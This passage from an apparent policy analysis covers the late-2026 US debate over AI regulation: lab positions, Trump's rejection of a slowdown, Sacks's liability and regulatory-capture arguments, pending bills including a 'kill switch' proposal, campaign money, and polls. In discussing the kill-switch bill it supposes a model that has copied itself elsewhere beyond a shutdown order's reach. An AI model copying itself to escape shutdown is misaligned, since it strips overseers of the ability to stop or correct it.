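| June 2026 | Anthropic | From disclosure to compulsory testing, with a power to block releases | Mythos Preview had shown that the risks were real |
| July 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Supports building tools to pace AI | Progress may one day be too fast for the world to handle |
| September 12, 2026 | Anthropic | Asks the industry to slow down now | AI was speeding up its own development; the Hugging Face hack |
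| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Wants rules on training and internal use, and a waiting period | One company's defection could endanger everyone |
| November 30, 2026 | OpenAI | Wants shared limits on superintelligence | Even a well-aligned system might be beyond human control |
| November 30, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Supports a global pact | Humans must always control AI |

Google's position is the vaguest of the three, because a company can endorse human control without accepting any particular rule. Meta has moved the least. Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump before the cancelled signing in May and drafted much of the September accord, which leaves Meta's obligations voluntary. Meta employees signed the July letter, but VandeHei and Allen's account of the November appeals includes no statement from the company.

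### Trump's rejection

Trump dismissed the September call within a day. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things he said would not happen (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026), and he didn't want to give up America's edge over China.

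Trump's language became stronger over the next two days. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and himself as a sufficient guardrail. He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

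The serious argument is that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose both its lead and its influence over how people build the technology. Amodei accepts this danger and proposes pairing domestic rules with stricter export controls on chips, a block on China's remote use of data centers, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation. This works only if those measures slow China more than the rules slow American companies, and nobody has shown that they would. Trump's remark about a smart president is much weaker, because he leaves office in January 2029 and the models will still exist after that.

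His opposition was also less firm than it sounded. Two weeks after calling the risks a hoax, he signed the September accord, which commits companies to controls against those risks but is not legally binding.

### Sacks's case for liability

David Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman that nobody was stopping them, and that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told the companies to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would supersede product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause. In Sacks's view, product liability and pressure from customers already give developers enough reason to be careful.

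Sacks was right that any company can slow down alone without permission, as Anthropic did in November. But American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, and a safety motive is not a reliable defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work, and the Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be the danger. Lawyers could distinguish a pact about AI training from one about prices, but few companies would want to be the test case. If Sacks meant that the companies should agree with each other, they might need the exemption he opposed.

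Liability does not require officials to predict which models will be dangerous, costs careful companies little, and applies to small developers, whom a law limited to frontier models would not cover. The European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, as Constantin notes, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. The EU also imposes safety duties on developers of general-purpose models, so it combines liability with regulation.

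The main weakness of liability is that courts act after the harm. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so liability gives it no added incentive to prevent damage beyond that amount. Victims also have to show which model helped an attacker, which may be impossible if the attacker used several. US courts have not settled when AI software counts as a product. Product liability is also mostly state law, and the White House's March 2026 framework, published while Sacks was still AI czar, would stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress wrote that provision broadly, it could weaken the remedy he relies on.

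His fear that federal approval would displace lawsuits has some basis. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims against its maker. But the ruling depended on the wording of the statute, and Congress can write a law that keeps such lawsuits. Aircraft makers, for example, have long needed federal certification and still faced lawsuits after crashes. The elements Amodei listed in June did not include immunity.

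### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would get rules that serve themselves. His argument, as VandeHei and Allen report it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing, audits and evaluators cost about the same whatever a company's size.
2. A large lab with a single family of models can afford them, while businesses that make many small custom models can't.
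3. The rules would therefore protect the largest labs from competition.

The first two steps are plausible, and rules have worked this way in many industries. The third depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's plan applies to frontier companies, so a firm that adapts a small model to read invoices would have no obligations under it. Congress or an agency could later lower the threshold, however. Some safety advocates would like wider coverage, because people can download small models and strip out their safeguards. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a law that covered smaller models.

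The rules could still protect today's leaders, because a new company approaching the frontier would first face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival. The speed limit might instead help rivals. If it applied only to models significantly more capable than any before, the leader would have to wait while others caught up.

Investors gave no sign of expecting the plan to ruin Anthropic. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. The rise is at most weak evidence for Sacks's view, because it reflects only one morning's trading and investors may simply have liked the company's promises on security.

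Critics on the left make the same charge but draw a different conclusion. Noah (2026) argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump was foolish to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. It also asked for mandatory independent audits and federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

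Much of this matches what Amodei proposed in November. If groups with no stake in Anthropic's profits want the same audits, the audits probably aren't meant only to help Anthropic. The coalition's demand would also help guard against regulatory capture, because compulsory audits would constrain companies little if the companies wrote the standards themselves.

Amodei's plan has met resistance more because it comes from him than because of its details. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, described a "chilly reception" outside his company. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the leaders of AI companies as a political liability. A member of Congress who likes the plan may therefore prefer to introduce it without mentioning its source.

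### The bills in Congress

VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after the September call there were still no new laws. There was no shortage of proposals:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Developers must take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying advanced models, or pay at least $1 million a day | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
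| "Kill switch" bill | Representative Ted Lieu (D), with Republican support | Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies | Announced in July 2026; not law |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Senators from both parties | A duty of care for developers, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws | Under discussion in September 2026; not law |
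| Cantwell framework | Senator Maria Cantwell (D) | A federal role in testing models | Principles released in October 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Federal duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which displace state duties in those areas | Pending |

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill comes closest to licensing, because a developer that stays out of the program can't lawfully deploy its model. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation.

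Lieu's bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a power to use when a model is already causing an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order could work on a model running on the company's own servers, but it would do little about one that people had already downloaded or that had copied itself elsewhere.

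*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that was probably part of the same effort. The draft combined the strongest safety power in any of these proposals with the preemption that industry wanted. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Courts and agencies would define those steps over time, so developers would know less in advance about what they had to do.

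That combination could win or lose votes on both sides. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders two days later rejected any trade of strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Market-first conservatives wanted preemption but not a federal power to block models. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) concluded that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

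Cantwell's framework matters more than most statements of principle because she is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee when her party takes control of the Senate, and the chair decides which bills get a hearing and a committee vote. She was the committee's senior Democrat when she released the framework, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

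### Campaign money, polls and the midterms

Both sides of the regulation debate spent money on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. It supported candidates who favored light national rules over state laws. Fifteen months after the group started, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's memo asking for shared limits on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible because both call for national rules, but his money had helped candidates who were unlikely to vote for strict ones.

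In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Anthropic was therefore helping to elect the people it wanted to regulate it, which lends some support to the accusation of regulatory capture, even if the rules would bind Anthropic too.

Democrats won both chambers. Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The groups' results are a poor measure of their effect, because when one party wins by a wide margin, any group that backed more of its candidates will seem successful. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, was more confident and told Stanton that voters had sent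 a message that they were "unhappy about AI".

Polls support her account of what people think, though not of why they voted as they did. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the priority should be keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Respondents had to weigh safety against speed, which makes the result more informative than asking whether people like safety. But slower development was the only downside of the rules given in the question, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had included China or jobs. The choice was also about keeping rules, which may be easier to support than adding new ones.

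A much smaller majority, 55%, thought slowing AI would be good in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026. The two polls' questions differ too much to show a trend, but the results suggest that a bill requiring safety tests would be popular and that one presented mainly as a slowdown would divide people more. But few voters choose a candidate on this issue alone, so a member of Congress can ignore the majority at little risk.

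### What Democratic majorities can do

A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in November that AI would be "a top priority of the new Democratic majority", Stanton reported. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything the Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Cohen thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Parthasarathy is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

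Even without Trump's signature, the new majorities can call executives and officials to testify and subpoena documents such as the unpublished framework for voluntary review. They can also refuse to pass any preemption bill that sets a ceiling on state law, which keeps Congress from overriding the laws in California and New York for at least two years. In the autumn of 2026, Senate negotiators were treating the override of state laws as part of a bargain, and from January industry will have to offer more in exchange for it.

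Congress can also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants or that members feel they have to pass, usually the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him within ten days, 81 to 13 in the Senate. But the bill already had overwhelming support from both parties. Republicans who would override a veto to fund the military might not let Democrats add an AI licensing system to a defense bill.

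Testing by the government or by independent evaluators probably has the broadest support. Hawley, Blumenthal, Cantwell and the populists who wrote to Trump in May all want it, and the Trump administration already tests models by agreement. Incident reporting is also promising. It is in the FRONTIER Act, and PYMNTS noted in June that a House Republican had introduced a separate bill on it. A power to block releases has sponsors in both parties but also determined opponents, including market-first conservatives and, so far, the president. The proposal for a waiting period for self-improving AI had been public for less than a week in early December, so it is too early to judge its support.

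Trump might find it hardest to veto a bill that wrote the September accord into law. He signed the accord, including its acknowledgment that turning its steps into law may make sense. Such a bill would make outside audits compulsory and let the government punish companies that skipped them. But Congress would also have to give someone the power to set common standards, which the accord still lacks.
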